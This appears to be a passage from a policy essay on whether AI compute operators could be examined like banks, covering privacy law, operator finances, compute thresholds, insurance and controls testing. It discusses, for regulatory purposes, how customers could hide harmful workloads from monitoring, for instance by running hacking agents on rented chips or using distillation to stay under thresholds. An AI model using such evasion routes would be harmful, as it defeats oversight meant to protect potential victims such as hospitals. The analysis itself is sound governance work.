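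The US Constitution gives customers little protection against such an examination. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and courts usually decide whether a search took place by asking if officials intruded on a "reasonable expectation of privacy". In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators had subpoenaed the defendant's checks and other records from two banks, which kept them because the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required it. The Supreme Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in these records because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks. Lawyers call this principle the third-party doctrine.

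Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which generally bars federal authorities from accessing a customer's bank records unless they use one of the procedures or exceptions it lists (U.S. Code, 2010). Under the exception for bank supervisors in the U.S. Code's *§ 3413. Exceptions*, the whole act doesn't apply when a supervisory agency examines records as part of its supervisory work. The agency doesn't have to notify the customer, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bank Supervisory Agency Exception* explains.

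The act protects individuals and partnerships of up to five people, but not corporations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Customers and Persons Covered*. Most customers who rent thousands of AI chips are corporations, so even an exact copy of the act for cloud companies would not protect them.

### What examiners owe in return

Bank examiners must keep what they read confidential. An examiner who reveals borrowers' names or collateral without permission commits a federal crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Another criminal law forbids federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn at work. Agencies can refuse public requests for examination reports, and banks generally may not publish the reports.

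These rules allow some sharing within government. Under the 2023 edition of the U.S. Code, an agency that passes records covered by the 1978 act to another agency must normally tell the customer within 14 days. But supervisors may exchange examination reports freely. They may also send records to the Attorney General if a senior official certifies that the records may be relevant to a federal crime (*12 USC 3412*), so a supervisor's file could end up in a criminal case.

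Compute operators and their customers would probably want stricter rules, because leaked model weights could do far more damage than a leaked loan file. A law could let examiners inspect such material without taking copies, but they would then face some of the difficulties the Federal Reserve's examiners had at Amazon in 2019.

### The rules for data on a cloud company's machines

The main US statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars companies that offer storage or computer processing to the public from giving the government customers' content, except in listed cases such as a warrant, an emergency or the customer's consent. With a subpoena, officials can get a customer's name, address, session times, types of service and means of payment. For most other customer records they need at least a court order, which requires them to show specific reasons to think the records matter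 to a criminal investigation.

The act has no general exception for supervisors. An examiner on a routine visit usually isn't investigating a crime, so this kind of court order would seldom be available. Congress wrote the act mainly for email and stored files, and it is unclear how every part applies to a rented cluster. The act probably wouldn't cover a landlord that supplies only floor space and power.

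Lu also compares the promises cloud companies make in their contracts. Amazon says it won't access or use customers' content without their consent, and will disclose it only to comply with the law or a binding government order. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and says it gives no government its encryption keys. Google's terms are looser, letting it process customers' data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. These promises don't exempt the companies from valid legal demands, but they may help a customer persuade a court that it reasonably expected privacy.

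The Supreme Court has also begun to limit the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained at least seven days of a robbery suspect's location records from wireless carriers without a warrant. The Court refused to treat the records like bank records, because they revealed so much about his life and he could hardly avoid creating them if he carried a phone.

The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a bank robbery had used a warrant to get Google's location data on phones near the bank. The Court held that this was a search, even though the data covered only two hours and a technology company held it. It compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers.

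The comparison helps cloud customers, but it isn't part of the holding, which concerns only phone locations. The majority also relied heavily on how hard it is to live without a smartphone. A start-up that rents 20,000 chips has made an unusual and deliberate business choice, so a court could reasonably treat it differently.

### Lu's argument

Lu published the most detailed study of these questions in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in fall 2025, before the decision in *Chatrie*. The conclusions depend on what the government would require of the operator:

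| Requirement | Lu's conclusion | How settled is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Report a customer's identity, payments and computing use | Probably lawful | Settled for bank and dialed-number records, but apparently untested for chip-hours |
| Judge whether a customer's model could be misused | Open to challenge | Argument |
| Search a customer's encrypted data | May be an unconstitutional search | Argument, with some support from lower courts |
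| Build a tool to decrypt the data | Probably compelled speech | Argument, because the best-known dispute ended without a ruling |

Usage figures resemble the dialed numbers that a phone company records, which the Supreme Court left unprotected in 1979. An operator needs the figures to run its business, and they don't include the customer's content. Lu also thinks a reporting rule would survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information if the burden is reasonable. A count of chip-hours meets that description more clearly than a judgment about whether a model could help a hacker, which is often a matter of opinion.

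Lu compares encrypting data to locking a briefcase, because customers who do it have taken a deliberate step to keep others out. Some lower courts have accepted passwords and encryption as evidence of a reasonable expectation of privacy. But according to Fallon, Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2025 that people generally have no such expectation in unprotected Google searches.

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government and not private companies, but a company that searches mainly to help the government can become its agent, so having the operator do the searching doesn't necessarily avoid the amendment. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse. US law requires online companies to report such images when they find them but doesn't require them to look, and several appeals courts have held that companies that search voluntarily are therefore not government agents. By the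 same reasoning, a duty to report dangerous training runs that the operator already knows about would be legally safer than a duty to look for them. The difficulty for an examiner is that an operator could limit what it has to report by choosing not to look.

Finally, Lu argues that requiring an operator to write decryption software would force it to express a view of privacy that contradicts its own promises. The best-known similar case is the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never settled the question.

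### How well does the argument hold up?

Lu's conclusion about usage figures looks sound for billing totals but less certain for detailed measurements. Wireless carriers also collect location records for their own business, yet the Court protected those records in *Carpenter* because of what they reveal. A monthly total of chip-hours reveals little, whereas very fast power readings might expose a model's structure. In 2001 the Court held that police had searched a house when they measured its heat from outside with a thermal imager. A data center isn't a home, so the case doesn't settle the matter, but an examiner shouldn't assume that every measurement taken from outside a workload raises no legal problem.

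The argument about encrypted data is stronger after *Chatrie*. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, would have asked whether the data was the user's property. He noted that the user could edit it, delete it and keep others away from it. A start-up usually has at least as much control over the weights it stores on a rented server. But no other justice joined his opinion, and it is unclear how far the majority's reasoning extends beyond phones.

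Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued the opposing case in 2001. He said that encrypting a message is like writing it in a foreign language, and that the Fourth Amendment had never protected people from officials who managed to translate their words. Lu replies that encryption keeps others out in a way a foreign language doesn't, because nobody can work out the key from general knowledge. Even if Kerr is right, he answers only part of the objection, because his argument covers decoding a message the government already lawfully holds, not forcing a cloud company to hand it over.

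Lu suggests that privacy-preserving technology could avoid much of the conflict by giving regulators only a limited answer. An audit in protected memory, for example, might release only one score. But the Supreme Court repeated in *Chatrie* that the amount of information officials obtain doesn't determine whether they have conducted a search. If the government compelled the audit, a court might still call it a search, though the small amount of information released would help show that the search was reasonable.

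Automatic monitoring raises a further difficulty. Lu describes a split among appeals courts over whether police may open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has viewed. Two courts allowed it, and one of them relied on a finding that Google's matching software was reliable. A workload classifier would be much harder to defend as reliable, since most of its alarms could be false when violations are rare.

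The compelled-speech argument is the weakest. Some legal scholars reply that software which merely performs a function isn't speech. A 1994 law, still in force, also requires telephone companies to design their networks so that police with proper authority can tap calls. But it doesn't make a company decrypt a customer's messages when the company lacks the key, and an operator lacks the key when its customer uses confidential computing. A government could also avoid Lu's objection by banning confidential mode on very large clusters, since the operator would have to stop offering a product but wouldn't have to write any decryption software. The ban would expose every large customer to more risk of theft, and customers could still bring a Fourth Amendment challenge if officials later read their data.

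### Do the rules for regulated industries help?

The warrant rule in *Chatrie* applies when officials look for evidence of a crime. Inspectors who check whether a business follows regulations usually need a warrant if the owner refuses entry, but they can get one more easily because they don't need evidence that the particular business has broken a rule.

Inspectors may not need a warrant in "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a junkyard that dismantled cars. The Court set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and it must need warrantless inspections to make the regulation work. The law must also tell owners what to expect and limit inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

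The Court interpreted this exception narrowly in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). By five votes to four, it struck down a city ordinance that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand and made it a crime to refuse. It said it had recognized only four closely regulated industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards), and that licensing requirements and sanitation rules weren't enough to add hotels to them.

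Compute operators currently resemble hotels more than gun dealers, because the United States has no general licensing system for them, although export controls apply to their chips. If Congress created such a system and justified it by the danger to the public, that would strengthen the case for adding operators to the list of closely regulated industries, though *Patel* suggests that the Court would be reluctant to add them.

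An examiner may not need the exception to see the operator's own records. The Los Angeles ordinance failed because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker hear their objections before they faced punishment. The Court said the city could demand registers by administrative subpoena, which an official can issue without first going to a judge, as long as the hotel could challenge the subpoena. Under fairly settled law, Congress could give examiners a similar power over operators' billing records.

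In *Stoner v. California* (1964), however, the Court held that a hotel clerk couldn't consent to a police search of a guest's room. An operator's records are like the hotel's guest register, while the customer's code and data are more like the belongings in the room. Even if operators became a closely regulated industry, *Burger* wouldn't clearly allow examiners to search what their customers store.

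### Could a license or contract supply consent?

The Supreme Court said in 1972 that a gun dealer who accepts a federal license knows that officials will inspect the dealer's records and stock. A license for compute operators could include a similar condition. Accepting the license would be good evidence that an operator had agreed to inspection of its own affairs, but its customers wouldn't have agreed to any inspection.

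The license could therefore require operators to put an inspection clause in their contracts. Lu finds that courts disagree about such clauses. In 2020 a federal court held that a man had consented to Microsoft's search of his files by accepting its terms of service. In 2010 an appeals court held that an internet provider's right to access emails didn't end its customer's expectation of privacy. In 2014 another court held that a passing reference to law enforcement wasn't enough for consent, but that a clear warning of active cooperation was.

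A contract for 20,000 chips should satisfy that last test more easily than terms that people accept without reading, because lawyers on both sides will have read it. But if the law required every operator to include an inspection clause, a customer could avoid it only by buying its own chips or going abroad. Courts sometimes refuse to let the government make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for permission to do something, and it is unclear how they would rule on such a clause.

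### Do business customers have a weaker claim?

The Supreme Court said in 1950 that corporations can't claim the same right to privacy as individuals, and that agencies may ask for corporate records to check that a company is obeying the law. The demand must be within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant. A start-up would therefore find it hard to resist a demand for its own training records that meets these conditions.

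But companies have Fourth Amendment rights. In 1978 the Court ruled that federal safety inspectors needed a warrant to inspect the working areas of a plumbing and electrical business that had refused them entry. A start-up could also argue that its model is a trade secret and thus its property, and that the government would owe it compensation if it broke a promise of confidentiality and destroyed the model's value.

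The privacy interest also depends on the workload. If the start-up's servers are training a model on licensed textbooks, the interest is mostly commercial. If they are answering users' questions, the protected memory may contain medical worries, legal problems and private letters. As individuals, those users have a better argument under *Chatrie* than the start-up does. An examiner would therefore probably have the strongest legal claim to usage records, a weaker one to training data and code, and the weakest to users' conversations.

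### How European law differs

European officials can often inspect a company without a judge's prior approval, provided that a court can review the inspection afterward. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this in a 2015 competition case involving the railway company Deutsche Bahn. But it annulled two of the three inspection decisions because, before the first inspection, the European Commission had told its inspectors about a suspicion outside that inspection's stated purpose. For the same reason, it would be risky to use a DORA inspection of a cloud company's resilience to search for dangerous AI training.

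Trade secrecy is usually not a valid reason to refuse an examiner's request. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose information to public authorities, which must then protect it. Personal data needs more care. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an authority may process such data when necessary for a task assigned to it by law, but it should collect no more than the task requires. An examiner counting chip-hours, for example, would have no good reason to collect users' prompts.

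EU law also limits what foreign examiners can obtain. The Data Act requires cloud companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU when access would conflict with EU law or a member state's law. If an American examiner ordered a cloud company to hand over a start-up's training data from a server in Ireland, the company might be unable to obey both the order and EU or Irish law.

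## Could a compute operator have anything like a capital ratio?

Even with every legal power they wanted, examiners would need a way to decide how much risk is too much for a particular operator. Bank examiners use the capital ratio for this. An operator could calculate a similar ratio for its own finances, though with less reliable numbers. But it has no sound way to calculate one for the harm its customers might do.

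### What the ratio needs

The ratio works for banks because of five features of lending:

- Losses have a common unit. A bad mortgage and a bad business loan both cost the bank money.
- Past losses give regulators a basis for the risk weights. Banks have made millions of loans and know how many borrowers failed to repay.
- Exposures add up. Two $5m loans come to $10m, although both may fail at once.
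- Capital absorbs the loss. When a borrower defaults, the bank's shareholders lose money before its depositors do.
- Positions change slowly. Most of the loans on the books at the end of March are still there at the end of June.

Regulators also draw on experience to set the required level. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is keeping a capital benchmark of 13 percent for major banks, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). People can argue about whether the figure should be 12 or 14 percent because they know roughly how much banks lost in earlier crises.

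### Debt secured on chips

An operator's own finances have most of these features too. Its debts, rents and customers' payments are all measured in money, and a loss reduces its capital just as it would a bank's. The main weakness is the short record of past losses, because companies have rented out AI chips on a large scale for only a few years.

CoreWeave, an American company that rents AI chips to developers and technology companies, shows how heavily some operators borrow. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reports revenue of $3.661 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and net interest expense of $846 million, or 23 cents for every dollar of revenue. CoreWeave planned capital spending of $37–39 billion, nearly three times the revenue it expected for the whole year.

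Operators like CoreWeave often use their chips as collateral. An examiner can count the chips, but estimating their future value is harder. Unlike an office building, which may last for decades, a chip loses value whenever a much faster one appears, even if it still works.

Suppose an operator buys 50,000 chips and their servers for $2 billion, of which it borrows $1.5 billion. Two years later it has repaid $500 million. If we ignore its other assets and debts, its capital is the value of the chips minus the $1 billion it still owes. The accountants spread the cost of the chips evenly over their expected life:

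| Expected life | Value after two years | Capital | Capital as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.33bn | $0.33bn | 25% |
| 5 years | $1.2bn | $0.2bn | 17% |
| 4 years | $1bn | $0 | 0% |

The chips and the debt are the same in every row. Companies disagree about how long a useful life to assume. CoreWeave has used six years, while Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI technology was changing quickly.

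An examiner could test the estimate against resale prices and current rents. A long contract with a reliable customer would justify a higher value than the resale price, but only while the customer keeps paying. A slump in AI that bankrupted the customer would probably also lower the chips' resale price. Risk managers call this "wrong-way risk". Because of it, resale prices from a good year overstate what a lender could recover in a slump.

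Some operators' access to credit may already be limited. Dina (2026) reports in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* that CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured debt for the time being in November 2026, and quotes an analyst calling the company "a structurally challenged business". Unsecured lenders have no claim on particular chips, so they depend on what is left after secured lenders have taken their share. An examiner would therefore want to know which chips the operator has not yet pledged.

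### Leases and other commitments

Operators also sign long leases on data centers. Suppose one leases a building for 15 years at $100 million a year and rents all the computing in it to a single customer for five years. When the customer leaves, the operator still owes $1 billion in rent and has to find new customers, probably after buying new chips. An examiner can see this mismatch by reading the two contracts. The balance sheet may be less helpful, because under US accounting rules companies add a lease to it only when the lease begins. A lease on an unfinished building appears in the notes to the accounts.

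The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. The Bank also estimates that their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.

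*Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the $4 trillion includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit as well as debt. The figure is not an estimate of losses. Banks have conversion factors for their promises, but regulators have set none for an order of chips or a guarantee of another company's rent. The choice of factor would matter a great deal. If $1 trillion of the total were debt and the rest were promises (an invented split), a factor of 20 percent would give an exposure of $1.6 trillion, and 50 percent would give $2.5 trillion.

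Circular deals make the exposures harder to add up. EconoTimes describes arrangements in which one company finances a project, supplies its equipment and buys its services. For example, a chip maker might lend an operator $1 billion to buy its chips and promise to rent any that the operator can't rent to others. If the chip maker then got into trouble, the operator could lose its lender, its supplier and its customer of last resort at once, even though the promise had made its income look safe.

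Many of these arrangements go through special purpose vehicles, which are separate companies set up to own a particular project. Morningstar reports that the hyperscalers support them with leases and guarantees. Banks gave similar support to such vehicles before the 2007–2009 crisis and bore most of the losses. An examiner who read only the operator's accounts could easily miss the leases and guarantees, so the examiner should also get the vehicles' contracts.

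### Dependence on a few customers

CoreWeave reduced its reliance on its largest customer during 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. At the start of the year, one customer accounted for 85 percent of its backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned. By the end of the year, no customer accounted for more than 35 percent.

However, the backlog had grown from $15 billion to $66.8 billion. The largest customer's commitments were worth about $12.8 billion at the start of the year and possibly as much as $23.4 billion at the end. That customer therefore made up a smaller share of CoreWeave's backlog, but the amount CoreWeave could lose if it failed may have nearly doubled.

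*Primary documents*, an anonymous wiki that quotes CoreWeave's annual filing with US regulators, lists a commitment of up to $6.5 billion from OpenAI and an initial one of up to $14.2 billion from Meta, both running into 2031. In the filing, CoreWeave says its long contracts are likely to keep its business concentrated among a few customers. US national banks, by contrast, generally can't lend more than 15 percent of their capital to one borrower without good collateral.

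Customers have also started to finance CoreWeave. In *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, Global Data Center Hub (2026) calculated that customers' advance payments in the third quarter exceeded the company's operating cash flow, and reported that CoreWeave expected another $9 billion of prepayments. CoreWeave could lose both future revenue and part of its funding if a large customer failed, and the customer could lose its advance and its computing if CoreWeave failed.

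Bank examiners look at concentrations of risk and access to cash separately from the capital ratio. Examiners could divide a compute operator's capital by a weighted total of its chips, customer contracts and commitments, and compare the result across operators. The first weights would be little better than guesses, but regulators could improve them as contracts ended and old chips were sold.

### Operation counts as a crude risk weight

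A financially sound operator can still host very harmful work. For that risk, the nearest equivalent to a risk weight is a legal threshold on the number of computing operations, such as the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations for training a model. A model below the threshold effectively has a weight of zero, while the developer of a model above it has extra duties.

There is a reasonable case for such thresholds. Ansari lists three advantages of regulating computing rather than data or algorithms: large training runs are detectable because they need buildings and a lot of power, governments can deny people access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. More operations tend to produce a more capable model if the methods are similar. Officials can estimate the number of operations before anyone uses the model, and most customers never come near the threshold. Heim and colleagues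 likewise aim their proposals at customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

Bank risk weights are crude too. In the simple example of a bank's ratio, a careful company and a reckless one both had a weight of 100 percent. Many such errors cancel out over thousands of loans, but they may not for AI, because a single workload could do most of the damage.

A fixed compute threshold covers different models over time as training runs grow and algorithms improve. Ansari reports that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows sixteenfold in two years, so a threshold that once covered only the largest models soon covers many ordinary ones. But if better algorithms halved the operations needed each year, a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model two years later with only 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold.

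These two trends call for opposite changes. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. That would spare developers of ordinary models but also exempt more of the capable models that efficient methods make possible. Developers can save even more operations through distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. A count of the small model's operations would not include those used to train the large one.

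### Could regulators calculate better weights?

To replace the threshold with a proper risk weight, regulators would need to know the average loss from each kind of workload. Money could serve as a rough common unit for these losses. Governments already put a price on deaths when they decide which safety rules are worth the cost, and the US Department of Transportation has used a figure of more than $13 million per death.

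The probability is much harder to estimate. If ten of a thousand similar loans default, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that the true default rate is between about 0.5 and 1.8 percent. If 200 large training runs have all ended without a disaster, the true disaster rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, at the same level of confidence. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, the average loss per run could be anything from almost nothing to $1.5 billion.

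Even this calculation depends on the next run being like the last 200, although developers are usually trying to build something more capable. Wills describes many of the risks of AI, especially the most serious ones, as speculative for now. Regulators therefore can't derive a weight for these risks from past losses, even though the risks may be large.

Regulators also cannot measure risk by adding up operations. One training run of 10²⁵ operations may produce a much more capable model than ten runs of 10²⁴, although the totals are equal. And once anyone can download a dangerous model, training a second one like it may add little risk. Banks have a milder version of this problem. Borrowers in the same industry may default together, but the amounts they owe can still be added.

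### A translator and an intruder

Operation counts are least useful for small workloads. Suppose two customers each rent 64 chips for 30 days at $2.50 per chip-hour, and both run the same open-weight language model, which anyone can download. One customer uses it to translate business documents, while the other uses it to run AI agents that break into other companies' computers.

| What the examiner can measure | Translator | Intruder |
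|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 46,080 | 46,080 |
| Bill | $115,200 | $115,200 |
| Operations, at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ per second | 6.6 × 10²² | 6.6 × 10²² |
| Type of work | Inference | Inference |

Both customers use less than a hundredth of the operations in the European threshold, which applies only to training anyway. An operator can often work out the type and amount of computing without reading a customer's code, but these are the same for both customers.

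Network traffic might reveal the intruder, because its agents have to contact many strangers' computers. But the intruder could run the attack software on a cheap server elsewhere and use the rented chips only for the language model. The operator would then see encrypted text going in and out for both customers.

Reading the intruder's code might not show whether the intrusion was authorized either, because security companies use the same kind of software, with permission, to test their clients' defenses. An examiner would have to find out whether the owners of the target computers had agreed.

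The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has provided some evidence that attackers don't need the most advanced models. Its November 24, 2026 blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, discussed a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers provide unauthorized access to other companies' models. One of the hacking programs, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

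The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacks. The agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run on a large scale. This is good evidence that modest models can increase ordinary crime, but it doesn't show that small workloads can cause a catastrophe.

The NCSC believes that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so the damage depends partly on the victims' defenses. The same agents running on the same 64 chips might fail against a well-defended bank but shut down a poorly defended hospital. A bank examiner can estimate what the bank would recover from a borrower's collateral, but an examiner at a data center has no list of the hospitals that an intruder might attack.

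### Whose money is at risk?

Suppose the intruder does $20 million of damage to a hospital. Unless someone sues the operator, the $115,200 it received would slightly improve its capital ratio.

Liability law could change this by making the operator pay for some of the damage. The operator would then have a financial reason to check its customers, and the expected cost of claims would belong in its accounts. But the hospital would have to trace the attack to the operator's chips. It would probably also have to show that the operator had been careless, which is difficult if the customer looked legitimate and encrypted its work. Making operators liable regardless of fault would remove the need to prove carelessness, but operators might then refuse small or unfamiliar customers.

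Liability works better when the customer is a large AI developer whose model causes an accident. Victims know whom to sue, and the developer has money. Wills still doubts that traditional liability can deal with harm to society as a whole, such as the misuse of AI to develop weapons. A company also can't lose more than it owns. An operator with $500 million of capital has little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, since either would bankrupt it.

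### What insurance could add

Governments could require operators or their customers to buy insurance, so that victims could collect some compensation even if the company went bankrupt. The United States already requires this of trucking companies. Those that haul ordinary freight between states generally need at least $750,000 of liability cover, while those that carry the most dangerous cargoes need $5 million. A similar rule for computing might require more cover for larger training runs, which would be a crude form of risk weighting.

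The rule for trucks depends on knowing the cargo, and shippers have to declare dangerous goods. The intruder would falsely declare that it was translating documents. An insurer would find this as hard to disprove as an examiner would, although it could refuse to insure customers who wouldn't answer its questions.

Insurers could probably manage the risk of ordinary cyberattacks, because they receive enough claims to learn which precautions reduce losses. They have more trouble with events that hit many clients at once, such as a flaw in a model that thousands of companies use. Many policies also exclude some of the worst cases. Since 2023, for example, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required specialist cyber policies to exclude certain losses from attacks by governments.

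Insurance against very rare disasters is compulsory in the nuclear power industry. US reactor operators must buy $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to roughly that amount, so victims of a larger accident would have to rely on Congress for help.

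Large AI developers and operators could form a similar pool. Each member would then have a reason to care how careful the others were. But nuclear regulators know where every reactor is and what it does. An AI pool would have to decide whether to charge members by chips, operations or revenue, and none of these would distinguish compute used for translation from compute used for intrusion. The pool could pay victims, but it couldn't measure how much risk each member added.

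### Minutes instead of months

A bank's loan book changes over months or years, so a quarterly report is still useful when examiners read it. A cluster can switch tasks much faster. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, and a server whose disks deliver 5 gigabytes a second can load it in about half a minute. A customer who switched tasks every ten minutes could run nearly 13,000 of them in a 90-day quarter.

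Banks' trading positions also change by the minute, but banks can check their risk estimates against each day's profit or loss. An operator could measure its workloads just as often, but it would have no daily loss to compare with its estimates, because victims may not discover an attack for months and may never learn where it came from.

Checking at random times could partly solve the problem of speed. Suppose the translator secretly ran intrusion agents for two hours every night. An examiner who checked at one random moment on each of 30 days would have about a 93 percent chance of checking at least once while the agents were running. But the examiner would still have to recognize them, and the readings might look no different from those of translation.

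The largest training runs are easier to follow because they take weeks. The operator's chip count, debts and main customers change slowly enough to track in quarterly reports.

The risk from a trained model can also outlast the customer's contract. A bank's exposure to a borrower ends when the borrower repays the loan, and a compute operator's exposure to a customer likewise appears to fall to zero when the customer stops renting. But if the customer has trained a dangerous model and copied the weights to another country, people may go on using the model for years.

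## Could examiners judge the operator's controls, or examine its customers instead?

Bank supervisors can't look at everything a bank does. They spend much of their effort judging whether the bank manages its risks well, and check only a sample of individual loans. An examiner who can't see what customers compute could similarly judge how carefully an operator chooses its customers, responds to complaints and cuts off people who cause harm.

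Judging the operator's controls is the best reply to the objection that nobody can see the workloads. At large banks, the Federal Reserve concentrates on how the bank identifies and controls risk, and leaves the bank responsible for the risk. Its examiners check the underlying data when a question is especially important or they suspect the bank's summary is misleading. As Tarullo points out, they can't measure a bank's chance of failure the way an environmental agency measures a factory's emissions.

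A bank examiner who doubts a loan's grade can check the loan file, but an examiner at a cloud company who doubts a customer's description of its work often has nothing further to check. Examiners would therefore have to rely more on an operator's controls than they do on a bank's, with less evidence to test them against.

### The case for supervision

Wills argues for supervising AI developers because governments know less about the technology than the companies do, so detailed rules could soon be out of date. Supervisors could begin with regular reports on a developer's activities, safety measures and test results, then ask for more documents or sit in on internal meetings if something worried them. They could give informal advice, delay a product or, in an extreme case, revoke a license. Wills notes that governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power and drug safety, where companies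 also know more than officials.

Some supporters want this supervision to be continuous, with staff assigned to each company. They argue that a company can prepare for an annual inspection, and that a model may become dangerous long before its release. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. Governments could afford similar teams for the handful of US companies that build the most advanced models, but not for every business that rents chips. Supporters concede that AI has no agreed measures of risk like those in finance. A team that knew a developer well might notice that the developer's safety tests had become easier, but it would have no accepted way to measure how much the risk had grown.

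Wills also acknowledges that supervisors may make arbitrary decisions, or go easy on an industry that pays much better than the government. The longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore sets three conditions for supervision: no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve the aim.

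The last condition is hard to meet at a cloud company if the aim is to catch a customer training a dangerous model, because supervisors could study the company for years without learning what that customer was training. It is much easier to meet if the aim is to stop operators from ignoring warnings about their customers.

### What a controls examination would test

Almost any operator can produce a written policy, so the examiner would have to test whether each control works:

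| Control | Possible test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Repeat the search for the owners of some large customers | The operator's search stopped at a shell company |
| Abuse reports | Trace a sample of complaints to the final decision | Staff closed cases without looking at the account |
| Staff access | Compare the list of people who can reach customers' machines with the staff roster | A former employee's login still works |
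| Logs | Change a setting on a test machine and look for the entry | An administrator can delete the entry |
| Incident drills | Choose an emergency and watch staff respond | Nobody on the night shift has authority to act |
| Cutting off a customer | Suspend a test account in every data center | The account keeps running in one of them |

Financial regulators already expect large cloud companies to rehearse outages. A drill about a harmful customer would test different skills. Staff might get a phone call from a stranger at 3 a.m. and have to decide from that alone whether to cut off a customer who pays $1 million a day.

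Resale complicates the last test. If the harmful customer rents through a reseller, the operator may only be able to suspend the reseller's whole account, which would also cut off many innocent customers. The examiner should check whether the contract requires the reseller to act quickly and whether anyone has tried out that process.

### Tracing a complaint

Suppose an operator received 2,400 abuse reports in a quarter, of which 400 alleged hacking or other serious harm. The examiner draws 60 of the 400 at random and picks a few others by judgment, such as cases that staff closed within minutes and repeated complaints about the largest customers.

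In one of the random cases, a hospital complained that a machine on the operator's network had tried thousands of passwords on the hospital's systems at 2 a.m. The examiner would:

1. Find the hospital's original email and compare its arrival time with the time staff opened the case.
2. Check which customer was using the machine's internet address at 2 a.m. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so staff who looked it up the next day might have blamed the wrong customer.
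3. Look for the evidence that staff relied on, such as that night's network records.
4. Read the customer's explanation and see whether anyone verified it. If the customer claimed to be testing the hospital's defenses with permission, staff should have asked the hospital.
5. Find out who decided the case, and whether a salesperson who wanted to keep the customer took part.
6. Confirm that staff carried out the decision. If they suspended the account, the billing record should show no chip-hours after that time.
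7. Search for new accounts with the same payment details or identity documents.

If staff had closed three of the 60 random cases without evidence, the error rate in the sample would be 5 percent, and the true rate among all 400 would probably be between about 1 and 13 percent. As in loan review, the examiner would leave the hand-picked cases out of this estimate. Repeating the test at several operators would show which ones did unusually badly. Bank supervisors make similar comparisons when they study one issue across many banks.

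This sample comes from the operator's own list, so it can't include complaints that the operator never recorded. The examiner should also ask hospitals, internet providers and cybersecurity agencies which complaints they sent the operator. If they sent 40 and the list contains only 34, the operator has to explain the other six.

Even perfect results would cover only harm that someone noticed and traced to the operator. If an intruder ran the attack software on another company's server, the victims would complain to that company instead. A customer secretly training a dangerous model might cause no complaints.

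### Good procedures can accompany high risk

Three large US banks, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic, failed in the spring of 2023. Tarullo notes that they had mostly complied with the regulations before they rapidly deteriorated.

Supervisors rated Silicon Valley Bank's management as satisfactory until 2022. By then the bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Supervisors did notice some weaknesses, but according to the Federal Reserve's own review, 31 of their findings were still unresolved when the bank failed, about three times the average for similar banks. So a bank's management can be rated well while its risk is growing, and examiners can find poor controls without getting the bank to fix them in time.

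Tarullo expects bank supervision to keep failing periodically, even under officials who believe in it. One reason is that senior officials can't easily tell how well examiners are doing, so they standardize the work, which may discourage examiners from using their judgment. The same could happen when examiners review compute operators. If examiners always measured how fast staff closed complaints, an operator could improve its score by closing them without investigating.

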